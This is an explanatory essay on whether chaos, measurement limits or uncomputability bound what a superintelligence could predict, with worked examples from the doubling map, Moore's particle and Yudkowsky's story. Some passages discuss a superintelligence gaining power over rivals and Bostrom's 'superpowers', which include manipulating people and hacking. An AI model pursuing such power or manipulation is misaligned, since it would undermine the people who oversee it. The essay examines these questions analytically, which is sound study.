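# Whether computing power or measurement limits what a superintelligence could predict

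## What prediction requires and what might limit it

A prediction is a statement about what a system will do. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, meteorologists predict rain a few days ahead, and nobody reliably predicts which song will be a hit. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, would presumably predict some things better than people do. How much better depends on what limits human forecasters. If they lack reasoning ability or computing power, a superintelligence could predict much further ahead than they do. If they lack facts about the present that no one can collect, or if chance partly determines the future, a superintelligence would face the same obstacles and might not predict much further ahead than people do.

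### Laws, data and computation

The classic picture of perfect prediction comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in it, and that is vast enough to analyse all these facts together. For this intelligence, "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes" (*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, English translation, 1902). Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

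In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, Neil Lawrence (2026) splits the powers of Laplace's demon into laws, data and computation. The laws describe how one state of the system leads to the next. The data describe the initial conditions, which are the system's state when the forecast starts. Computation then carries that state forward. Astronomers have long had enough of all three to forecast comets. Laplace describes how Alexis Clairaut calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Halley's comet and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the start of April 1759. The comet rounded the sun that year. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference lies in human ignorance.

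Lawrence points out that Laplace used the demon to explain why people need a theory of probability, and that it was never his main point. Laplace expected human minds to remain infinitely far from the demon. A superintelligence would fall somewhere between the human astronomer and the demon, and it might improve on the three requirements at very different rates. More thought can produce better laws and faster calculation, but it does not by itself produce a measurement that nobody has taken.

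### The doubling map

A forecaster can know the exact laws, have ample computation, and still fail. A simple example is the doubling map, an exact law that requires only simple arithmetic. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, 0.6 becomes 0.2 (the fractional part of 1.2), and 0.2 becomes 0.4.

The difficulty is easier to see in binary. The first digit after the point shows which half of the range the number lies in, 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper. The second digit shows which half of that half, and so on. Doubling the number moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, and keeping only the fractional part deletes the digit that crossed the point. Each step therefore removes the first digit after the point, and the second takes its place.

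*Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (Caprara and Vulpiani, 2016) follows a number that begins 0.110100001011. Suppose a forecaster's instrument reads only the first four of these digits.

| Step | True value (binary) | True value (decimal) | What the forecaster knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110100001011… | 0.8153… | 0.1101…, so between 0.8125 and 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.10100001011… | 0.6307… | 0.101…, so between 0.625 and 0.75 |
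| 2 | 0.0100001011… | 0.2614… | 0.01…, so between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.100001011… | 0.5228… | 0.1…, so between 0.5 and 1 |
| 4 | 0.00001011… | 0.0456… | nothing: anywhere between 0 and 1 |

The forecaster's margin of error doubles at every step until it covers the whole range, so *n* known binary digits of the starting number are used up after *n* steps. Doubling the instrument's precision adds one digit and therefore one step. Forecasting ten more steps requires an instrument about a thousand times more precise, and forecasting 100 steps ahead would require knowing the starting number to about one part in 10<sup>30</sup>.

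No computer can make up for a measurement that reads too few digits. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (Abbott, Calude and Svozil, 2015) describes a predictor as two parts: a measuring device that extracts a finite string of digits from the world, and a program that either turns the string into a prediction or makes none. A successful predictor must be able to make any number of correct predictions with no wrong ones. To predict the state of the doubling map *k* steps ahead, the device only needs to read digit *k* + 1 of the starting value, which the program then copies. If the device cannot read that far, no program succeeds.

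Scientists call this behaviour chaos, or sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Tiny differences in the starting state grow until two systems that began almost identical no longer resemble each other. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate of that growth. For the doubling map it is the natural logarithm of 2, which means that differences double at each step. If forecasters can measure a chaotic system only imperfectly, it has a predictability horizon, a lead time beyond which a forecast does no better than long-run averages. This horizon lengthens only with the logarithm of measurement precision.

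A chaotic system can still follow fixed laws. Caprara and Vulpiani distinguish determinism, which concerns how nature behaves, from predictability, which concerns what someone with limited knowledge can work out. A swinging pendulum and the doubling map both follow deterministic rules, but only the pendulum is easy to forecast far ahead. Caprara and Vulpiani cite the mathematician John von Neumann as a case of misplaced confidence. He did not know about deterministic chaos, and he expected powerful computers to predict the stable regions of the atmosphere and let people control the unstable ones.

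Most real systems are easier to predict than the doubling map, though, because their errors grow unevenly instead of doubling at every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of an error that grows by factors of 4 and 3, shrinks to a third, then grows by factors of 4 and 2. After five steps it is 32 times as large, an average of one doubling per step, but a forecaster who knew the system well could have forecast the third step more precisely than the second. The same article calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable, since weather forecasts are useful every evening. It also points out that real forecasters, unlike someone working with the doubling map, have only approximate laws, and that in a nonlinear system even a small mistake in the model will eventually spoil the forecast, however good the data. A superintelligence might be able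 to improve these models a good deal.

### Uncomputable problems and imagined machines that solve them

Computation has limits that have nothing to do with measurement. A problem is uncomputable if no ordinary computer program can solve it, however much time and memory the program has. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case.

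The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own code. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When run on its own code, D would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

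A halting oracle is an imagined device that can correctly determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop, which H could not do. Turing described machines with oracles attached in 1939. Toby Ord's *Hypercomputation* (2002) surveys these and other designs for hypercomputation, which is computation that solves problems no ordinary computer can. One design takes one unit of time for its first step, half a unit for its second, a quarter for its third and so on. It completes infinitely many steps within two units, so it could run any ordinary program and determine whether it ever stops. Ord notes that, by the same argument used against H, a machine with a halting oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind.

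The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* treats it as an open question whether an ordinary computer can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The answer matters less for the limits of prediction than it may seem, because a forecaster with such a computer could still lack information about the system's starting state. With the doubling map, a forecaster who knows only the first four binary digits of the starting number cannot work out the fifth, because those four are equally compatible with a 0 and a 1.

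### Which uncertainty can be removed

Statisticians call uncertainty reducible, or epistemic, if better data, models or reasoning would remove it. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty is what remains for the best possible forecaster with the information available. Laplace gives the example of three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. Someone who knows only this should give a probability of one third that a ball drawn from the third urn is black. That probability should rise to one half if they learn that the first urn holds white balls, and to certainty if they learn the same of the second, even though the contents of the urns haven't changed.

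Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the information available. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a die roll, the textbook case of chance, is random only relative to a coarse model that leaves out the microscopic details of the throw. A richer model that included those details would make the same uncertainty reducible.

Richer models need the right data, and more of the usual data may not help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case with an unknown factor that has two equally likely values and leaves no trace in the conditions under which the data are collected. A forecaster could gather such data forever and learn nothing about the factor, though a single observation under a different condition would reveal it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which observations a forecaster can make. A superintelligence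 with access to the same records as everyone else might have to run an experiment or place a sensor before its intelligence could improve its predictions.

### Exact outcomes, probabilities and scores

A forecaster who cannot predict an exact outcome may still be able to predict probabilities. At step 4 of the doubling map, the forecaster cannot say where the number is but can justifiably say that it has a 50% chance of lying in the upper half. Caprara and Vulpiani show that this holds widely. If a forecaster starts with a smooth spread of possible values, the map soon stretches it evenly over the whole range, almost regardless of its original shape, so the probabilities settle even though the exact path is lost. Weather services similarly run a model many times from slightly different starting states and report a 30% chance of rain if it rained in 30% of the runs. Abbott and colleagues deliberately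 exclude such forecasts by defining prediction as requiring certainty, so a system can be unpredictable in their sense and still allow very useful forecasts.

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on Monday, 60% on Tuesday and 30% on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday, the gaps are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squares are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the mean is about 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

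A perfect Brier score of 0 requires certainty as well as accuracy, so irreducible uncertainty makes it unattainable. If the best possible forecast for an event is a 30% chance, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and greater intelligence cannot lower it without new information. A mediocre score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the forecaster was poor or the question was hard.

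For quantities such as incomes or grades, researchers often use R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. Suppose four people stay in their jobs for 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. Guessing the average, 5, for everyone gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, a total of 20. A model that predicts 4, 4, 6 and 6 has squared errors of 4, 0, 0 and 4, a total of 8. It leaves 8/20 of the variation unexplained, so its R-squared is 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average.

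### Five views of the limit

Richard Lipton (2014), in *Laplace's Demon*, lists chaos, quantum randomness and computational complexity among the objections that people have raised to Laplace. Applied to a superintelligence, the main positions come to five:

- Greater intelligence: people forecast badly because they reason badly and use little of the evidence within their reach, so a far better mind would see far ahead.
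- Uncomputability: some questions about the future are beyond any ordinary computer, and only hypercomputation could answer them.
- Chaos and measurement: small errors in the data grow so fast that neither intelligence nor computing power extends a forecast by much.
- Quantum chance: some outcomes have no earlier cause that would settle them, so even a perfect instrument would find nothing to read.
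- Self-reference: a forecaster is part of the world it forecasts and its forecasts can change what happens, which is also the starting point for proofs that no perfect predictor can exist.

These positions can be combined, and each may be right about a different system. Much of the disagreement is about how fast errors grow. Better calculation helps a great deal when errors grow slowly, as with comets, but soon stops helping when they double quickly. People also disagree about what data a superintelligence could get. It might read millions of sensors and private messages, more than any human analyst could take in, and still have no access to what someone will decide next year. It also matters whether the system reacts to the forecast. Investors who believe a forecast of a crash will sell at once, whereas a comet's path stays the same after an astronomer publishes a forecast.

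The last disagreement is about whether gaining power over rivals requires predicting what they will do years from now. If it does, a short predictability horizon would protect them. But an agent that notices changes sooner, reacts faster and prepares for several outcomes at once might not need to predict that far ahead.

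## The case that greater intelligence would bring far greater foresight

People can expect a superintelligence to see much further ahead than humans without believing in Laplace's demon, as long as they believe that human forecasters are far below the best that anyone could achieve. Writers on AI often call this gap headroom. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) describe two kinds of task that lack it. People already do some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, almost perfectly because they are so easy, while other tasks are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. They argue that chaos makes some kinds of prediction this hard, but accept that many other tasks leave ample headroom.

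One commenter on their post objected that it conflated whether a machine could be omniscient with whether it could far outperform people. The commenter gave the example of an AI that could do whatever ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do working together at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI would not know everything, but it would show that abilities far beyond ours are possible. The case for far greater foresight therefore depends on how far people are from the limit of what is possible, which the existence of chaos does not settle.

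### Regularities that nobody has found yet

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much. In its simplified example, planning requires prediction, and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, so planning works only to a limited extent and superintelligence is impossible. The same reasoning would show that humans are impossible. Since people plan successfully all the time, a world full of chaos must still contain enough regularity to plan with.

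Few people make the argument that this refutes. Heninger and Johnson conclude only that chaotic systems offer "diminishing returns to intelligence", which is compatible with human planning and some improvement on it. The essay also considers a stronger version, in which humans have already found nearly all the useful regularity in the world and only chaos is left. According to the essay, this would be very hard to show, because the argument would have to allow for the progress people expect to keep making and also rule out every way of avoiding or altering chaotic systems. Without such an argument, it concludes, there is no principled reason to assume that little regularity remains.

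Past discoveries give some support to the idea that greater intelligence would improve foresight. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists additions to knowledge between 1925 and 2025, including the structure of DNA, the theory of computation, econometrics and major advances in the study of forecasting. A discovery can also make a field more predictable. As Kaj Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until modern meteorological theory gave them reliable cues.

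But past discoveries do not show where the remaining ones are. There might be much left to discover in biology and almost nothing in daily share price movements. The doubling map has no regularity left to discover, yet forecasts of it still fail within a few steps. The argument assumes that forecasts usually fail because people have missed a pattern, but they may fail because nobody has measured the starting state well enough.

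One commenter under Heninger and Johnson's post argued that predictability depends on the predictor, since a system that people cannot predict might be partly predictable for something that collects and processes more data. Another replied that even an arbitrarily intelligent reasoner with a perfect understanding of fluids would soon fail to predict their motion unless it also knew their starting state perfectly. Both can be right, because better data keep a forecast accurate for longer, but not indefinitely.

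Forecasters can look for evidence on this one field at a time. If very different methods all levelled off at about the same imperfect accuracy, even with increasing computing power, they would probably have captured most of the patterns in their data. That would be evidence that greater intelligence would not improve predictions much in that field, although a new kind of measurement still might.

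### Learning more from the same data

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a different argument through a short story. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and people read the sequence as binary digits. The changes stop after a month and a half and 4,194,304 digits.

The digits come in groups of 32, and the sequence roughly repeats every 512 groups, which suggests a grid with rows of 512 groups. After years of analysis, two main theories remain: the grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. To test the theories on unseen data, researchers show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second grid arrives ten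 years after the first, and its first 128 digits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. People have to make major revisions to the physics after the third grid, but they learn little from the fourth, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that data limit what anyone can infer. On average, one binary digit can rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 20 ideally informative digits could pick out one possibility from about a million. Yudkowsky thinks people who hear that a limit exists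 wrongly assume that it must be close to what they are used to. He judges efficiency against Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis, and he thinks human science is nowhere near it.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal agreed that the first few frames of the falling apple would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre move further across the picture than markings near its edge. Some markings disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. An AI could infer from this that it is seeing a solid, three-dimensional object. But later frames add less and less. Once the AI has worked out that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The same pattern appears in Yudkowsky's story, where the later grids contain few surprises.

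The video may also contain no usable evidence of the law of gravity. Under Newton's theory, two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of only a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. On a webcam they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Someone who had never heard of the Earth would take this as evidence against attraction between masses. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would explain the video more simply than an enormous unseen mass below the picture. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specialised balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal reveals that the sample pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics whose code did not include Newtonian gravity or general relativity, so no amount of intelligence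 could have found the real law of gravity in them.

Part of this dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. He says only that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity as one hypothesis, while titotal takes him to mean that it would give the theory a fairly high probability. titotal also accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did, given the same experiments. Both therefore agree that a more intelligent system would learn more from existing data, but they disagree about how much information three frames of video contain.

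A good reasoner has many chances to infer unknown laws, because the same laws apply in every observation. But the fine details of a chaotic system's starting state may leave no trace in the available data. Yudkowsky himself notes that a digit carries no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with, and a forecaster faces this problem with the doubling map. His argument supports the claim that a superintelligence would find better laws and make better use of records, but it does not show that a superintelligence could do without the missing measurements.

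The test in Yudkowsky's story would also work on real forecasters. Researchers could give weaker and stronger reasoners the early part of the same records and compare their predictions of the rest. If much stronger reasoners did no better, the early part would probably contain little more information about what came later. Forecasting contests between people and AI systems are a rough version of this test.

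### Averages and limits that survive chaos

Some forecasts remain possible long after chaos has made the details unpredictable. The motion of a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first, can soon become impossible to predict precisely. But if nothing pushes the pendulum, it can never swing higher than its starting energy allows, and a forecaster can state that limit for any future date. Averages can also remain predictable. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can reliably predict the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems and that a superintelligence might do so better.

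They also describe two cases in which even the statistics are hard to predict. Chaos is non-stationary if the averages change unpredictably over time. It is multistable if the system can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. Suppose a system will fluctuate around either 10 or 50, depending on a starting difference too small to measure. A forecast of 30, the midpoint, would be wrong either way. A forecaster could at best give a probability for each pattern.

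Human history may be closer to this than to the doubling map. Sotala repeats a question from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein about how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. If such small accidents can change the course of a century, a forecaster cannot assume that they will average out.

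Steady averages also give a superintelligence an advantage only if people have overlooked them. Anyone can look up how often it rains in April, for example. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns in complicated chaos that people have missed, but could not recover most of the lost detail. The argument would look weak for any system whose long-run statistics kept changing in ways that no earlier record suggested. A forecaster's 90% ranges would then miss the outcome far more often than one time in ten.

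Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post applied similar reasoning to people. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour inherently unpredictable, and that this might make people harder to manipulate. One commenter replied that nobody should expect to forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, and added that brains must work by picking up regularities in the world, since they reliably enable people to travel to the moon and survive in Antarctica. Another pointed out that many people already manipulate others well without being superintelligent, and others argued that intelligence is more about steering events than predicting them. These replies give good reason to think that influencing someone requires much less than a full forecast of their behaviour, but they do not show that a superintelligence could predict that behaviour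 much further ahead than people can.

### What research on experts suggests

Sotala draws on research into how people become good at prediction. Experts learn patterns that let them recognise a situation and know what to expect from it. In an example from Klein's work on firefighters, a lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire, but the water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that kind. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed just after they left.

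People can learn such patterns only in fields that have them. Kahneman and Klein concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy when observable cues have a stable relationship to outcomes and experts get fast, clear feedback. They thought firefighting largely met these conditions, but that the future prices of individual shares and long-term political events were practically impossible to predict from such cues. Sotala replies that whether a field has usable cues depends partly on who is looking for them. Machine learning programs can already judge people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends can.

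Experts also imagine how a situation will develop, and Sotala thinks AI could improve on this a good deal. Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causal factors and six steps, perhaps because of limited working memory. Simulations this simple can still be useful. One professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor's main mistake was believing the government would close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had said. An AI could include thousands of factors, investigate many of them at once and correct the model after each mistake.

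Superforecasters, people whose predictions of world events have been consistently among the most accurate, are the most direct evidence that ordinary forecasters fall short of what is possible. In the Good Judgment Project, a research project whose participants competed at forecasting, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Sotala notes that superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others, and he infers that better foresight need not require exponentially more computation. The inference is fair, but it weakens the case for enormous simulations, because the superforecasters' advantage seems to have come largely from judging better which factors mattered. The gain in lead time is also limited, since Sotala cites evidence that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance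 for events three to five years away.

Sotala gives a more general reason to expect that prediction could improve beyond the human level. Human intelligence is constrained by the size of the birth canal, the brain's energy use and the speed of nerve signals. These constraints have nothing to do with how predictable the world is, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped human intelligence exactly where more of it would no longer help. This is a strong argument that people predict less well than is possible, but it does not show how much less well. Sotala also cites a study of exceptionally talented young people, in which 3% of the most able quarter later gained tenure at a top-50 American university, compared with 0.4% of the least able quarter. This suggests that greater ability helps even among the very able, although an academic career is a poor measure of foresight.

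Sotala concludes that a single plan that accounts for every possibility is "surely impossible", even for a superintelligence, but that an AI could adapt to events faster than its opponents. He cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who study forecasting and argue that the consequences of a surprise are often easier to predict than the surprise. Superforecasters have shown no ability to predict events like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could predict whether the Taliban would then hand over Osama bin Laden. Sotala's case would be much weaker if AI systems with far larger memories repeatedly failed to beat the best human teams in fields with good feedback, or if adding factors to their models soon stopped improving predictions of new events.

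### Strategic planning as a separate ability

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists strategic planning as one of six "superpowers" that an AI might develop. It includes forecasting, setting priorities and working out how to achieve distant goals against intelligent opposition. The other five are improving its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and producing wealth. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

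Bostrom thinks that a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but that a more limited system might have only some of them. For example, a very large collection of humanlike digital minds might be enormously productive and still lack superhuman strategy. Outstanding ability in engineering or business therefore would not show that a system had outstanding foresight. Defining a strategic superpower also does not show that the future is predictable enough for anyone to have one.

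Bostrom's broader reason for expecting such powers is that humans came to dominate the Earth with only slightly more mental ability than other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, objects that much larger increases in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far larger brain but no corresponding increase in power. A participant in the reading group raised the possibility that humans owe their power mainly to storing and sharing knowledge and less to general intelligence. If so, much of human foresight comes from records and methods built up over generations. A superintelligence could study all of these far more thoroughly than any person, but it would still have to wait for new observations to add to them.

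## What unlimited computation would and would not add to prediction

Chaos makes forecasts unreliable when forecasters know the present only approximately. Mathematicians and physicists have also described systems with simple, fixed laws whose eventual behavior no computer program can work out, even from a perfect record of the starting state. If many real systems were like this, computation would limit prediction before data did, and a machine that could solve uncomputable problems would predict much further ahead than any ordinary computer.

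### How a moving particle can run a program

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, and that symbol and its current state determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters and which way it moves one place along the tape. For any program, there is a Turing machine that can run it. If the motion of a physical system copies these steps, predicting whether the system will ever reach a certain condition means solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for every case.

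In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) designed such a system around a single moving particle. He began with the horseshoe map, a standard example of chaos that stretches a region, folds it and lays it back over itself. Each point that stays in the region is labelled with a sequence of 0s and 1s that is endless in both directions, such as …0110.1001…. The digits to the right of the dot give one coordinate and those to the left give the other. Digits further from the dot affect the position less.

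Each application of the horseshoe map just moves the whole sequence one place to the left. As with the doubling map, a forecaster can look up any future digit in the starting sequence, so Moore describes the system as "chaotic, but not complex".

Moore then extended the rule to a more complicated "generalized shift," which reads a few digits near the dot, replaces them, and moves the sequence left or right. The digits it reads determine both the replacement and the direction. In his example, the rule reads one digit to the left of the dot and two to the right. The table below shows this rule applied to one sequence.

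| Step | Sequence | Digits read | Replacement | Direction of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | …0010.10100… | 0.10 | 1.11 | left |
| 2 | …00111.1100… | 1.11 | 0.01 | right |
| 3 | …0011.00100… | 1.00 | 0.01 | left |
| 4 | …00100.1100… | 0.11 | 0.00 | right |
| 5 | …0010.0000… | 0.00 | 0.11 | right |
| 6 | …001.01100… | 1.01 | 0.10 | right |
| 7 | …00.010100… | 0.01 | 1.01 | left |

The sequence returns to its starting point after seven steps. Other sequences are much less regular. When Moore ran the rule from a random start, patterns repeated for a while and then broke up.

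Rules of this kind can imitate any Turing machine. Moore writes the machine's internal state into the sequence beside the symbol the machine is reading. The rule then reads the state and the symbol together, replaces both and shifts the tape, as the machine would. When the machine stops, the digits beside the dot encode its halting state. The points whose labels have those digits beside the dot all lie in one block of the plane, so the machine stops if and only if the moving point enters that block.

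The particle carries out the rule by bouncing between mirrors. The current point is where it crosses a flat surface from below, and the mirrors then send it round to cross again at the next point. Pairs of parabolic mirrors stretch or squeeze the bundle of possible paths, and the design needs only a finite number of mirrors. Whether the particle will ever cross the halting block is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every starting point, even if the starting coordinates are exact fractions. It is also undecidable whether a path ever repeats and whether such a system is chaotic.

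Nearby paths in Moore's example separate more slowly than in ordinary chaos, because the sequence wanders left and right and its typical net movement grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If a forecaster knows 30 digits on each side of the dot, those digits would typically last for about 30², or 900, steps, compared with 30 steps in the doubling map. A system can therefore be easier to forecast in the short run than the doubling map and still have a long-run future that no program can determine.

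### Fluids, billiard tables and waves

Moore called his systems "somewhat contrived", but later researchers found the same behaviour in more familiar settings. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues designed a steady flow of frictionless fluid that can run any program (*Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, 2020). For any program and any chosen piece of output, they can specify a starting point and a region of the fluid. A speck carried from that point enters the region if and only if the program stops with that output. The flow fills a three-dimensional sphere, a curved space of finite volume, and they had to tailor the geometry of part of that space. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a version in ordinary flat space.

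In *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, Miranda and Ramos (2025) construct a Turing-complete system with only one ball on a flat table with fixed walls, although parts of the walls have infinitely many ever-finer wiggles. They suggest that undecidability may also arise when planets or stars repeatedly pass close to one another, but they offer an analogy, not a proof.

Waves can be uncomputable in a different way. A number is computable if some program can calculate it to any accuracy. In *The wave equation with computable initial data* (1981), Richards and Pour-El described a wave that starts out computable and later becomes uncomputable. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) gives a version in which the uncomputable value occurs at a single specified place and time. Because the time is specified, this example might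 seem to threaten ordinary forecasts more than Moore's does.

The difficulty comes from how the example describes the starting wave. In three dimensions, the later height of a wave depends on the slopes of the starting wave as well as its heights, and a program that can calculate every height may be unable to calculate the slopes. *Comparing representations for function spaces in computable analysis* (2015) recounts how Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed that the wave's evolution is computable with a suitable choice of function spaces, which in effect requires the description of the starting wave to include its slopes. The example is therefore better evidence that incomplete descriptions of the present limit prediction than that computers cannot predict waves.

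### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run it or simulate every step. The horseshoe map has a shortcut, since looking up a digit gives its state any number of steps ahead. There is no shortcut for Moore's particle, which might still reach the halting block even if it has not done so after a billion steps.

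Wolfram (1985), in *Origins of Randomness in Physical Systems*, argued that many physical systems perform computations so complicated that their behavior looks random in every practical experiment, even without outside noise. He suggested that this is the basic origin of turbulence in fluids. If he was right, a forecaster with enough computing power and the exact starting state could predict some of what looks like chance.

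But undecidability and irreducibility limit forecasts with a deadline much less than forecasts about what will ever happen. An ordinary computer can find out whether a program stops within a billion steps by running it for a billion steps. It can also simulate Moore's particle up to next Tuesday. If a process is irreducible, the forecaster has to simulate every step, but a computer that runs faster than the process will still finish first. Most forecasts that matter to people have deadlines, and for those the practical question is whether the computer is fast enough.

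### Why noise removes undecidability

David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that limits of this kind are "inviolable". They are inviolable as theorems, but they apply only to systems that meet their conditions. Moore's particle, for example, has to store the whole tape in its exact position. In the coding that Cardona and colleagues use, the digit *k* places from the dot changes the position by 2/3<sup>*k*</sup> of the width of the square. If the square were one metre wide, the 21st digit would move the particle by about the width of an atom, so even the slightest vibration would scramble the rest of the tape.

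Friction can also stop the computation early. If the fluid in their example has any viscosity, the flow slows exponentially and a speck in it covers only a finite distance, so the computation completes only a finite number of steps. But *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) constructs steady viscous flows on certain curved spaces that can still run any program.

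Even the long-run statistics of a system without noise can be uncomputable. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) studied systems with noise, in which each step lands at a random spot within a small distance of where the system's law would have sent it. They proved that a program can calculate the long-run statistics of such a system to any accuracy, for almost every size of noise, if the system stays within a bounded region and its law is computable.

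A related argument by Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, explains this in terms of memory. They define a system's memory as the most information it can carry from one moment to the next. For a simple one-dimensional system, noise of one part in a billion leaves about 30 binary digits of memory. A computer with that much memory has only about a billion possible states. If it follows fixed rules and runs for more steps than it has states without stopping, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. An ordinary computer can therefore work out whether such a machine ever stops.

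Braverman and colleagues propose that, in general, a physical system with limited memory can perform only computations that need a comparable amount of memory, even with unlimited time. They proved versions of this for certain noisy systems, but the general claim is a postulate. They also note an exception for systems that can spread out without limit. A desktop computer resists noise very well, and with unlimited storage it could run any program, but the storage would need unlimited space.

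Their results also allow for problems that are computable in principle but not in practice. A large body of gas or a human society has vastly more memory than 30 digits, and calculating its long-run statistics might take longer than the age of the universe. Noise does not rule this out. A much faster computer could help a good deal with such systems without computing anything uncomputable.

### Predictable averages and unpredictable outcomes

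Noise can make a system's long-run average easier to predict. Suppose a noisy system has two regions, A and B. At each step it has a 10% chance of moving from A to B and a 30% chance of moving from B to A. If it starts in A, its chance of being in A falls to 90%, then 84%, then 80.4%, and approaches 75%. If it starts in B, its chance of being in A rises to 30%, then 48%, then 58.8%, and also approaches 75%. The noise makes the starting point irrelevant to the long-run average, which can be found with simple arithmetic.

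For more complicated systems, a program can divide the possible states into many small cells, calculate the chance of moving from each cell to every other, and find the share of time the system spends in each over the long run. Noise blurs the fine detail in the boundary between starting points that lead to different outcomes. Without noise, that boundary can have new detail at every scale, so the method can fail.

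But noise does not help predict a single outcome. Someone who knows only the starting region cannot predict where the two-region system will be at step 1,000 with more than 75% confidence. Braverman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who cannot say whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a fairly accurate range of temperatures for 1 September next year. The noise that makes the averages computable also adds new randomness at every step, which a halting oracle would not remove.

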